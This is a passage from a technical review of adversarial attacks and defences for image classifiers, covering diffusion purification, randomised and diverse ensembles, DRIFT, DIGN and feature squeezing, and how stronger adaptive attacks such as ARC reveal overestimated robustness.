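Voting works fairly well against L∞ attacks because those attacks tend to change each pixel separately, and the added noise hides much of this fine pattern. Kassis and colleagues built an attack that makes smoother changes over wider areas. It adds a change δ to the image and then passes the result through a chain of filters, each of which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights can differ at every pixel, and the attacker adjusts them along with δ to minimise

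L(x′) + c · max(LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0)

Here x′ is the filtered image, and L is low when the system misclassifies it. LPIPS measures the visual difference between two images by comparing their features inside a neural network. The second term takes effect only when the difference exceeds 0.05, and the attacker discards any finished image above that limit.

This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.73% for one classifier and 3.13% for the other when DiffPure used 128 votes. With GDMP, accuracy fell below 0.5%. On ImageNet with eight votes, no combination of purifier and classifier kept accuracy above 0.4%. Replacing the ordinary classifier behind DiffPure with an adversarially trained one did not help, leaving 0.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

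These images can exceed the 8/255 limit, so the attack does not refute a claim about L∞ robustness. The visual limit is also less certain than a norm. Kassis and colleagues took the LPIPS threshold of 0.05 from earlier work without running a new study with people, and an attacker who optimises against LPIPS may find visible changes that it scores as small. The researchers did publish sample images, and they rejected StAdv as an alternative because it visibly spoiled ImageNet pictures when it had to defeat the vote.

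### The defenders' case and the running cost

The strongest argument for purification is that it achieved 47.72% robust accuracy with an ordinarily trained classifier, while AutoAttack reduces such a classifier to about 0% without a defence. The purifier was not trained on attacks either. Its robustness within the L∞ budget has also survived exact gradients and an attacker who averages over 128 random draws, unlike that of the fixed transformations or PixelDefend. Nie and colleagues found that adding an adversarially trained classifier improved accuracy under AutoAttack, but they used the weaker adjoint gradients, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

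The low-frequency attack weakens this case more than one might expect from its unusual budget. DiffPure's main advantage over adversarial training was supposed to be protection against unforeseen attacks, and Nie and colleagues used StAdv, an attack with no pixel-norm limit, as evidence of this. A defence said to protect so generally should withstand smooth changes that people hardly notice.

Kassis and colleagues suggest that future purifiers could follow random dynamics that the attacker cannot observe. DiffPure already draws fresh randomness for each input, but an attacker can average over it. A hidden but fixed process would go against Kerckhoffs' principle.

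Purification is also slow. Nie and colleagues measured 10.6 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image at t\* = 0.1, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone. On a newer chip, Kassis and colleagues needed 5.3 seconds for one purified copy, 6.5 for ten and 26.5 for 128. At 128 copies per image, purifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about three days. One step of an attack on 128 copies takes around 53 seconds, so 100 steps take nearly an hour and a half per image. This is why they tested only 256 images, so the 47.72% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

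Even the top of that range is well below the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached with adversarial training. Their network also has higher clean accuracy, 93.68% compared with 92.19%, and it classifies an image in a single pass.

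## Randomising the input or the model

DiffPure draws fresh noise for every image, but only as one part of its cleaning process. Other defences rely mainly on randomness. After the attacker submits an input, the system randomly chooses which classifier will answer or how to alter the input. The attacker may know every network and every probability but cannot know the choice, and Kerckhoffs' principle allows this kind of secret. The attacker therefore needs one change that works for most of the possible choices, which should be harder to find than a change that fools one known classifier.

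### A game with two classifiers

Suppose a system has two classifiers, A and B, and picks one at random with equal probability to classify an image. The attacker's best success rate on that image depends on how much the attacker is allowed to change it.

| Changes within the budget | Attacker's best success rate |
|---|---|
| Some fool A and others fool B, but none fools both | 1/2 |
| At least one fools both | 1 |
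| Some fool one classifier, but none fools the other | 1/2 |
| None fools either | 0 |

In the top row, either classifier alone would fail every time, so the coin flip halves the attacker's success rate. If one change fools both classifiers, the coin flip makes no difference. As with DiffPure, the cap applies only to a single attempt, and an attacker who can resubmit the image will do better.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, added up these cases over a whole dataset. Let a and b be the error rates of A and B under an optimal attack, and let s be the share of images in the top row. With a fair coin, the system's error rate under attack is

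(a + b − s) / 2

This is lower than the error of the better classifier only if s is larger than the difference between a and b. Otherwise the defender should always use the better classifier. A biased coin can never beat both of these options.

For example, if A and B each fail on 50% of images and s is 20%, choosing between them by coin flip reduces the error to 40%. If B fails on 80%, the error is 55%, which is worse than using A alone. Randomising between two classifiers can at most halve the error of the better one.

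*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Half of the inputs are negative and lie at 0 on a line. The rest are positive, with equal numbers at −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. Classifier A labels inputs below −0.5 positive, and classifier B labels inputs above 0.5 positive. Under attack, either classifier used alone gets every input wrong.

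Choosing between A and B with a fair coin reduces the total error from 100% to 75%. The attacker can still move the positive inputs to 0, where both classifiers output "negative". But moving a negative input to −1 fools only A, and moving it to 1 fools only B, so the attack on negative inputs works half the time.

### Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued that randomising can improve on any fixed classifier. If a defender retrains a classifier against the best attack on it, a different attack becomes the best one. They proved for two-class problems that some random mixture of classifiers always has a better worst-case score than a given fixed classifier. The proof assumes that the attacker does not randomise and incurs a small penalty for changing inputs. In their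 illustration, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier, seven after adversarial training, and an average of 6.5 against a mixture.

They turned this into a defence called boosted adversarial training.

1. Train network A with adversarial training.
2. Attack A on the training images, and train network B on the results in the ordinary way.
3. For each new input, use A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2.

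On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mixture kept an accuracy of 0.55 under adaptive PGD, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. Its clean accuracy was 0.80 instead of 0.83. Pinot and colleagues followed the usual advice for randomised defences and attacked the average loss, which they could calculate exactly, without sampling error, because the mixture had only two networks.

A simpler attack, which targets only network A, does better than the adaptive attack and shows that the robust accuracy of 0.55 was too high. It can fool A on 58% of images, if A is as robust as the adversarially trained network in the comparison. The system uses A 80% of the time, so its error is at least 0.58 × 0.8, or about 46%. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most about 54%, even if the attacker never fools B.

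The results under L2 attacks also looked odd. Doubling the budget from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.35, but the mixture's only from 0.60 to 0.53.

### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explained why adaptive PGD works poorly against randomised ensembles. The attack follows the gradient of the average loss. For linear classifiers, that gradient is a weighted sum of the directions that would fool each classifier, so the attack in effect targets an average classifier that the system never uses.

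Suppose the L2 budget is 1. Moving an image 0.9 to the right fools A, and moving it 0.9 upwards fools B. The average gradient points diagonally, and a full step along it moves the image about 0.71 in each direction, which fools neither. A full step straight to the right would fool A, and so succeed half the time. In the number-line example, the two gradients at 0 point in opposite directions and cancel out, so PGD may not move at all.

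Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, deals with the classifiers one at a time.

1. Start with the classifier that the system uses most often, and move towards its nearest decision boundary.
2. For the next classifier, add enough movement towards its nearest boundary to fool it, then scale the total change to fit the limit.
3. Keep the new change only if it does not raise the system's expected accuracy.
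4. Go through the remaining classifiers in the same way. For deep networks, repeat the whole process in small steps, treating each network as linear near the current image.

Unlike adaptive PGD, ARC provably finds a harmful change whenever one exists, provided the classifiers are linear and all label the image correctly. The change it finds is not always the worst one.

They then rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' defence on several networks. The table gives robust accuracy under L∞ attacks, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

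| Data and network | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Random pair, adaptive PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The pairs appear to be three to five points weaker than adversarial training alone, but the comparison is slightly unfair because the single networks faced only PGD. In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag also ran ARC on single networks, which left a ResNet-20 with 41.99% accuracy and a ResNet-18 with 48.72%. By that measure, the pairs are only about one point worse. The gain of 10 to 15 points disappears in both comparisons. In every case, the best policy under ARC was to use only the adversarially trained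 network.

Ten restarts raised the ResNet-20 pair's accuracy under adaptive PGD from 62.80% to 62.95%, although more restarts should never weaken an attack. The search did find changes with a higher average loss, but these fooled the networks less often, so average loss was the wrong objective.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks that had been trained so that attacks on one would rarely work on the others. Each network labelled about 87% of images correctly when the attack targeted a different one. When the system chose among them at random, accuracy was 43.36% under adaptive PGD and 14.88% under ARC. On average, ARC's changes fooled more than two of the three networks at once. An attack designed for one network may fail on another even when a different change would fool both, so poor transfer does not show that an image belongs in the top row of the first table.

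### A mixture that gains a little

The formula for two classifiers shows why the original pair was a poor choice. Network B had no real robustness, so b was about 100%. With a at 54%, choosing between the networks by coin toss would help only if s were above 46%. For that to happen, there would have to be no way for the attacker to fool both networks at once on about 85% of the images where A is vulnerable.

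Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore designed BARRE, a method that keeps every network fairly robust. It trains the first network with ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole mixture, while BARRE adjusts the probability of choosing each network.

Under ARC on CIFAR-10, five ResNet-20 networks reached 47.35% accuracy, compared with 41.99% for one. Four ResNet-18 networks reached 52.13%, compared with 48.72% for one. Much of this gain came from having several robust networks. Five ResNet-20 networks adversarially trained separately reached 45.77% when the system chose among them at random.

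Only one network runs for each input, so classification takes no more computation than before, although the defender has to store all the networks. Choosing a network at random helps, but only modestly. If five networks each had a 58% error rate under attack and no change to an input ever fooled two of them, a random choice would reduce the error to 11.6%. The actual error was about 53%, because most harmful changes still worked on several networks.

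### What an equilibrium does not provide

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the number-line example, both sides need to randomise to reach one. If the attacker always moved negative inputs to 1, the defender could switch to A and cut the error from 75% to 50%. If the attacker instead chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability, the defender has no predictable move to exploit.

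Meunier and colleagues proved that approximate equilibria of this kind exist under mild conditions, whatever the data. For any tolerance, however small, some random mixture of classifiers has a worst-case error within that tolerance of the best possible. An attacker could force the same error without knowing which mixture the defender would choose. Earlier results covered only restricted attackers.

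The theorem does not guarantee a low error rate. If attackers can make two classes look alike within the budget, the error at equilibrium is high and no mixture can reduce it. The theorem also doesn't show that randomness is needed, since a single fixed classifier may already be optimal. Meunier and colleagues note that an optimal fixed classifier always exists when the classes are far enough apart.

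Finding the best mixture is another problem. Their algorithm repeatedly attacks the current mixture and gives less weight to the classifiers that fail. After T rounds with L fixed classifiers, the excess error of the best mixture found is at most

2δ + 2M√L / √T

Here M is the largest possible loss and δ measures how far the attack falls short of optimal. More rounds shrink the second term but not the first, so a weak attack can leave a permanent gap. Computing the optimal attack is usually NP-hard, the same difficulty that Marro and Lombardi described for a single network.

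Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of two to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a simplified version of the method. The mixtures beat ordinary adversarial training by just over one percentage point, but training took 4 to 12 times as long. The final test used a version of PGD adapted to mixtures. A later attack such as ARC might remove a gain that small.

### Random changes to the input

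A system can also keep one classifier and randomly alter each image. If the alterations can take many values, this is like choosing from an enormous number of classifiers. The attacker cannot handle them one by one, so the gradient averaged over them matters more.

Let g_r be the gradient of the loss when the random draw is r, and let μ be the average of g_r over all draws. A small change δ raises the average loss by about μ·δ. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker does best to move every pixel value by ε in the direction of μ's sign, as with the linear classifier earlier. The gain is

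ε‖μ‖₁

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, compare this with an attacker who sees the draw first and can choose a different change each time. That attacker gains ε times the average of ‖g_r‖₁. Suppose two equally likely draws give gradients of (3, 1) and (−3, 1). An attacker who knew the draw would gain 4ε. The average gradient μ is (0, 1), so an attacker who must choose before the draw gains only ε, and randomness has removed three-quarters of the first-order gain. The protection holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works, though the formula is reliable only for small changes.

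Randomness also makes μ hard to measure. EOT estimates it by averaging K draws. Because the draws are independent, their errors partly cancel, and the expected squared error is

V / K

where V is the average squared distance between a single gradient and μ. Four times as many samples halve the typical error. This second effect makes an attack more expensive without making the classifier more robust, and an attacker with enough computing power can overcome it. When an attack with few samples fails, the result does not show which effect was responsible.

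BaRT, which Edward Raff and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies several random alterations in sequence, such as blurs, noise and colour shifts. Ye and colleagues note that its designers reported nearly orthogonal gradients from one PGD step to the next, but this did not make it robust. In 2022, Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues found that the BPDA attack used in the original evaluation worked poorly and had probably led to an overestimate of BaRT's robustness. Guesmi and Shafique later attacked BaRT on four ImageNet classifiers with BPDA and EOT, using perturbations of up to 4/255 and only five samples per step. Accuracy fell to 5–11% under PGD and 0–9% under AutoAttack. The alterations had also reduced accuracy on clean images to 51–74%.

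Yue Gao and colleagues identified a more general problem in 2022. Defenders usually train the classifier to give the right answer whatever the random alteration, but the less the alterations affect its output, the less they can protect it. If the output at every input were the same for every draw, the gradient at each input would be too, and the attacker could ignore the randomness. Gao and colleagues also found that many such defences had too little randomness to stop even ordinary PGD without EOT.

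Three recent defences have much better reported results, and two of them are meant to avoid this trade-off by making the gradients differ while the predictions stay the same. The figures below for all three come from their designers' own tests.

### DRIFT

DRIFT, from Guesmi and Shafique, places four small filters in front of a fixed ImageNet classifier and picks one at random for each input. Each filter adds a learned correction to the image. Training rewards correct answers and penalises the squared cosine between the gradients of different filters, so that a change designed to fool the classifier through one filter should fail with the others.

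Under AutoAttack with EOT at 4/255, accuracy was between 48% and 55% on four classifiers. The penalty on aligned gradients appears to account for almost all of this robustness. On one classifier, accuracy under adaptive PGD was 3.7% with filters trained without the penalty and 53.8% with the full method. Both versions had about 76% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about the filters.

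These tests used five EOT samples per step. Guesmi and Shafique also ran PGD on a vision transformer with more samples.

| L∞ budget | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, better averaging lowered accuracy by 19 points, and accuracy was still falling. There are only four filters, so the attacker can get the exact average gradient by running each one once instead of sampling. Five random samples include only about three different filters on average.

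DRIFT is a randomised ensemble of four networks that share most of their weights, so ARC would be a more suitable attack. Guesmi and Shafique's theorem limits how well a change made for one filter works on another, but an adaptive attacker targets all four. Even if the four gradients were at right angles and equal in length, an L2 step along their sum would still make half as much progress against each filter as a step designed for that filter alone. With n such gradients, the fraction is 1/√n, so this kind of disagreement between gradients is effective only when there are many filters to draw from.

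Guesmi and Shafique checked for gradient masking by comparing gradients with measured changes in the loss, and found that they agreed closely. This rules out broken gradients, but it does not show that averaging the gradients over five samples was enough.

### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 using neither method. Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 73.71% with about 358 times as much training computation.

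Their network represents features as arrows on a circle. The arrows start at random angles and turn in several small steps, pulled by the image and by neighbouring arrows. The neighbours are meant to correct an arrow that an attacker has disturbed. Before learning the class labels, the network is given two altered views of the same image and learns to predict its own representation of one from the other.

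The headline figure comes from the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which runs two forms of APGD, here with 20 EOT samples. A much simpler attack lowered accuracy further, to 70.59%. Habibi and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 and submitted the resulting images to their network. A white-box attacker could submit the same images, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, already below the adversarially trained record. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce it further. They had argued that the network's gradients were informative because the white-box attack lowered accuracy more than the query-only Square Attack, which left it at 81.81%. But the transferred images, made without the network's gradients, lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did. This suggests that the white-box attack was missing many adversarial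 examples.

Random starting angles do not seem to explain the result, because a version with the randomness switched off scored 76.81%. This fixed version makes the defence easier to test, since an attacker has no randomness to average over, but any masking must then come from the network itself.

The results also vary widely for reasons that nobody has explained. Two training runs with identical listed settings had similar clean accuracy, 87.91% and 89.61%, but robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. Letting the arrows move in four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% and reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%. Either a real source of robustness or a source of bad gradients could depend this much on the settings. It would be useful to test the runs that appeared robust on adversarial examples from the runs that failed.

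### DIGN

DIGN, the defence from Ye and colleagues, starts with an adversarially trained network and adds three things.

1. Freeze the original weights and insert a tiny network before each activation function in every channel. These adapters increase the number of parameters by about 6%.
2. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and train only the adapters on attacked, noisy images.
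3. After training, pass each noisy image 50 times through a bilateral filter, which smooths small differences between neighbouring pixels but keeps strong edges.

The system makes one random prediction, without voting. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy was 76.11% under the randomised version of AutoAttack with 20 EOT samples, compared with 46.99% for the network it started from. A gain of 29 points from a few extra parameters and no new data would be extraordinary, so the tests that remove parts of the system are worth examining closely.

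| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 82.19% | 46.99% |
| Starting network with noise | – | 39.04% |
| Adapters trained and used without noise | – | 45.45% |
| Noise and adapters, all weights trained together from scratch | 84.21% | 45.95% |
| DIGN without the filter | 82.97% | 69.99% |
| The same, with the noise switched off | 81.90% | 37.38% |
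| Full DIGN | 82.31% | 76.11% |

Switching off the noise hardly changes clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy from 69.99% to 37.38%, almost ten points below the starting network. The adapters have therefore made the underlying network less robust, and the apparent gain exists only while the noise is on.

One innocent explanation is that the adapters were trained with noise, so a test without it differs from their training conditions. Noise could also undo many attacks by moving images that lie just past a decision boundary back to the correct side. Roth and colleagues' detector relied on the same idea, and adaptive attacks defeated it.

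The other explanation is that the noise mainly prevents the attack from finding the right direction. Ye and colleagues measured the cosine between gradients for different noise draws on 100 images. Its average was 0.429 when they only added noise to the starting network, but 0.00095 for DIGN without the filter. If all the gradients have similar lengths, an average cosine of c means that the squared error of an EOT estimate, relative to the squared length of μ, is

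(1 − c) / (cK)

With 20 samples, this is about 0.07 for the starting network with noise and about 53 for DIGN, so the error in DIGN's estimated gradient is around seven times as long as the gradient. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient would take about 1,050 samples per step. These figures are only a rough guide, because PGD also averages over its steps, but 20 samples look far too few.

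The same cosine implies that μ is only about 3% as long as a typical single gradient. If that were true everywhere within the perturbation budget, even a perfect estimate of μ would at first help the attacker little, and some of the robustness would be real. The gradient measurements fit both explanations.

Results from attacks with different numbers of samples at least partly support the second one. Without the filter, DIGN's accuracy under PGD was 74.90% with 5 samples, 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30, so the attack had not converged. With the filter, accuracy fell only from 80.49% with 5 samples to 79.67% with 30. Ye and colleagues interpret this as greater stability. It could also mean that 50 rounds of filtering make each gradient uninformative, in which case averaging more of them would not help.

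Their other attacks support the same conclusion. The table gives the accuracy of full DIGN on the same CIFAR-10 task, averaged over 16 random predictions for each finished image.

| Attack | How it finds a direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | Exact gradients, 20 noise samples | 79.57% |
| PGD with a margin loss, 100 steps | Exact gradients, 20 noise samples | 78.26% |
| BPDA, 20 steps | No noise, identity in place of the filter's gradient | 75.81% |
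| Square Attack, up to 5,000 queries | No gradients, 20 predictions per query | 75.69% |

Ye and colleagues cite the last two results as further support for DIGN because they are close to the AutoAttack figure. But a query-only attack did better than 100 steps with exact gradients, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. BPDA ignored the noise and used a crude substitute for the filter's slope, yet it also beat exact gradients with the same number of steps, so exact gradients through this defence seem to be less useful to an attacker than approximate ones.

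DIGN's gradients were almost useless for L2 attacks. At a budget of 0.5, the starting network's accuracy fell from 82.19% to 58.18%, while DIGN's fell from 82.31% to 82.22%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, DIGN scored 42.30% on clean images and 42.32% under the same kind of attack. A classifier that gets more than half of its clean images wrong should have many correctly classified images close to a decision boundary, and a working attack should push at least some of them across.

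How Ye and colleagues chose the filter may have made this worse. They tried 44 settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy under PGD with 20 samples. Such a search can just as easily select a filter that makes this particular attack fail as one that makes the classifier more robust.

A better test would first attack DIGN with the noise and the filter both off, where exact gradients already reduce accuracy to 37.38%. The attacker could push the resulting images well into the wrong class, run them through the full system, and then improve them using hundreds of noise samples per step and BPDA for the filter. The BPDA attack in the table comes closest to this, but it stopped after 20 steps and had no random start. If the images still fooled DIGN with the noise back on, its robust accuracy would be far below 76.11%. If most of them no longer did, the noise would be giving real protection.

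## Ensembles of models and of weak defences

An ensemble combines the answers of several classifiers, and it is usually more accurate than any one of them because the other members outvote a single member's mistakes. Combining weak defences is attractive too. Suppose three detectors each miss half of all attacks. If their misses were independent, only 12.5% of attacks (0.5³) would get past all three, and about one in a thousand would get past ten such detectors.

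But an attacker who knows about the detectors can search for one change that all of them miss. Combining the detectors then helps only if no such change exists within the attacker's limits. False alarms add up either way. If each of three detectors wrongly flags 5% of clean images, independently of the others, a system that rejects every flagged image will reject about 14% of the clean ones.

A fixed ensemble runs every member on every input, unlike a system that chooses a model at random. An attacker can therefore treat the whole ensemble as one large network and run PGD on its combined output.

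### Why models share weaknesses

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even one with a different design. Researchers call this transferability. *TRS* (2021) counts an attack as transferring when both networks classify the clean image correctly and misclassify the attacked one.

Networks trained on similar data for the same task tend to pick up the same clues, so their gradients often point in similar directions. For linear classifiers the effect is easy to calculate. If the angle between two weight vectors has a cosine of 0.8, the best L2 attack on one classifier reduces the other's margin by 80% as much as an attack designed for it. *TRS* extends this to networks whose gradients change slowly with the input. For an attack that usually works on the first network, the probability of transfer is at least roughly

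C − k√(1 − S)

S is the lowest cosine similarity between the two networks' loss gradients, and C and k depend on the networks individually. The guaranteed transfer rate rises as the gradients become more alike.

### Three combinations of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each, using the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on up to 100 test images per dataset, and broke all three.

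**Feature squeezing.** In *Feature Squeezing* (2017), Xu, Evans and Qi introduced a detector that classifies an image and two simplified copies of it. One copy has fewer colour levels, which should remove small changes to many pixels. In the other, a median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which should remove large changes to a few pixels. The detector rejects the image if any two of the three probability vectors differ by more than a threshold in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences.

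This worked well against attackers who did not know about the detector. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), a version using only the median filter had a detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10.

He and colleagues ran the attack on the original image and the filtered copy at the same time, giving their gradients equal weight. They left the colour-reduced copy out of the gradient, because colour reduction has no useful gradient, but included it when checking each candidate image. They restarted from random points and kept the closest image that fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The attack succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had an average detector score of 0.168, which is less suspicious than the clean images' average of 0.225.

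Attackers may not need to model the squeezers. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks, run with stronger settings, also got past the joint detector with little visible distortion.

Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné proposed "specialists plus one", an ensemble with one generalist that covers every class and two specialists per class. One specialist covers the classes that attacks most often make the classifier confuse with that class, and the other covers the rest. With ten digits, this makes 21 classifiers. If the generalist and every specialist that covers a class agree on it, the system outputs that class. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, and it can reject an input when the vote is too divided.

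He and colleagues added up the losses of all the members that cover the attacker's target class t:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), t)

J is low when member Fⱼ outputs t. On MNIST, the attack made all the relevant members agree on the wrong digit for every image, so the system gave wrong answers with the highest possible confidence. The ensemble did worst on the confusions it was built to catch, since the attack needed an average change of 1.86 when the target was a digit commonly confused with the true one, compared with 2.50 overall.

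The last combination used three unrelated detectors that Carlini and Wagner had already broken individually: a network that examines pixels, a network that examines the classifier's inner layers, and the density score. The system rejected an image if any detector did. He et al. took the highest of the three detector scores as a single score and reused Carlini and Wagner's merged function, which treats "attacked" as an extra class.

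The table gives the average L2 distance of successful attacks.

| Combination | Data | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squeezers | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Two squeezers | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists plus one | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | Slightly below 0.18 | 0.18 |

Colour reduction was the strongest part in both squeezing tests. On MNIST, adding the median filter increased the distance an attack needed by only 23% over colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination seems easier to fool than colour reduction alone, probably because the separate attack on colour reduction missed adversarial examples closer to the original images. An image that passes the joint check will usually fool the colour-reduced copy too, so the combination should be at least about as hard to fool.

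The 81% increase for the specialists is probably also too high. The 1.38 figure seems to come from untargeted attacks, while the attack on the specialists had to produce a randomly chosen class, which is harder.

He and colleagues also measured how often an attack on one detector fooled the others.

| Attack designed for | Fools pixel network | Fools inner-layer network | Fools density score |
|---|---|---|---|
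| Pixel network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density score | 21% | 18% | 100% |

They suggest that this overlap is why the combination adds so little. But the bottom row shows that a joint attack can succeed even with little transfer. Attacks on the density score rarely fooled the two networks, yet the joint attack still found small changes that fooled all three detectors.

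### Networks trained to disagree

If the members of an ensemble are so similar that they share weaknesses, a defender can try to train them to be different. To do this without encouraging mistakes, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained networks to predict the correct class but rank the wrong classes differently.

For each network, they take the probabilities of the wrong classes and scale them into a vector of length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix M, and the diversity of the ensemble is

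det(MᵀM)

This is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two networks it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine between their vectors, so identical vectors score 0 and vectors at right angles score 1. The networks then train together to minimise

Σ cross-entropy of each network − α · H(average prediction) − β · log det(MᵀM)

H is the entropy, which is higher when the ensemble spreads its probability more evenly. Without it, the best solution would be for every network to give the correct class a probability of 1, leaving none for the wrong classes.

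Ideally, in an ensemble of three networks with ten classes, each network might give "dog" a probability of 0.7 on a photograph of a dog. One would divide the remaining 0.3 among car, frog and ship, another among plane, truck and cat, and the last among bird, deer and horse. An attack that pushes one network towards "cat" should then get little help from the others.

The loss rewards this pattern on the training images, but it doesn't require the networks to keep the right answer when an attacker changes the image. Even so, reported accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 23.4% for ordinary ensembles to 48.4%, with a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. Clean accuracy also rose, from 93.22% to 93.44%.

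Tramèr and colleagues saw no reason for this training to mask gradients and suspected that the attacks had stopped too early. Pang and colleagues had used ten steps, each one-tenth of the budget, so a pixel starting at its original value could reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction. It was also suspicious that, at a budget of 0.02, the ensemble had 31.0% accuracy under an iterative attack that left an adversarially trained ensemble with 27.8%.

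The re-evaluation used the released networks and the same budget of 0.01. Each row adds to the attack in the row above, except the boundary attack, which handles the images that PGD could not.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as first reported | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Boundary attack on the remaining images | 5% |
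| Boundary attack repeated | 0% |

The boundary attack, like HopSkipJump, starts from an image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves it towards the original. Pang and colleagues had tested many attacks, but three were close variants of one another and failed for the same reason.

Tramèr and colleagues broke two other ensembles in the same study. In one, based on error-correcting codes, each network answered a yes-or-no question about a different grouping of the classes, and the system chose the class whose expected answers best matched theirs. The implementation passed the networks' outputs through sigmoids and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed these steps and targeted each wrong class in turn, accuracy at the usual perturbation budget fell from a reported 57% to under 5%.

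The other ensemble, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. PGD reduced its accuracy to 1.5% by attacking the unweighted average of the networks' probabilities, even though EMPIR does not use that average to classify inputs.

### Making the gradients differ

Other designers tried to separate the members' gradients instead of their predictions. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) measured how much the members' weaknesses overlap by the cosine similarity between their gradients, and trained the members to have less correlated losses.

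*TRS* argues that dissimilar gradients are not enough. Two networks can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere while their jagged decision boundaries run close together, so a step that crosses one boundary soon crosses the other. Its training method therefore penalises similar gradients and makes each network smoother, so that gradients which differ at one point still differ nearby. The paper proves that attacks transfer poorly between smooth networks whose gradients are at right angles, and reports better results than earlier ensembles under eight white-box attacks.

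As with DRIFT's filters, an attacker can target all the members together even if attacks transfer poorly between them. The attacker also doesn't have to fool most of them. Suppose two networks correctly favour "cat", giving it 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and an attack makes a third give "dog" 1.0. Averaging gives "cat" 0.4 and "dog" 0.6, so the ensemble is wrong although two of its three members are right.

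*MORA* (2022) exploits this weakness. Ordinary attacks add up the members' gradients, which can partly cancel when training has made them differ. MORA reweights the members during the attack to focus on those that will do most to change the combined answer. It was tested on four kinds of diverse ensemble on CIFAR-10, including TRS and the method of Pang and colleagues, at a budget of 0.02, only about two-thirds of the usual one. Most of the ensembles had accuracies at or near 0%.

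Diversity may still help when the members are robust to begin with. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) describes a limit on an ensemble's expected loss under attack:

expected loss ≤ ensemble's training loss − diversity

The two terms conflict, because members that fit the attacked training images very closely tend to become alike, while members forced to differ may fit them badly. Diversity alone therefore guarantees little. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, found that better-designed code ensembles resisted adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles, and that adversarial training improved them further. Similarly, *CARE* (2024) found that adaptive attacks easily defeated simple ensemble defences on security data, and proposed adversarial training for the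 whole ensemble instead.

### How "Ensemble everything everywhere" works

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined several versions of the image, several layers of each network and several networks. The ensemble was meant to need no adversarial training.

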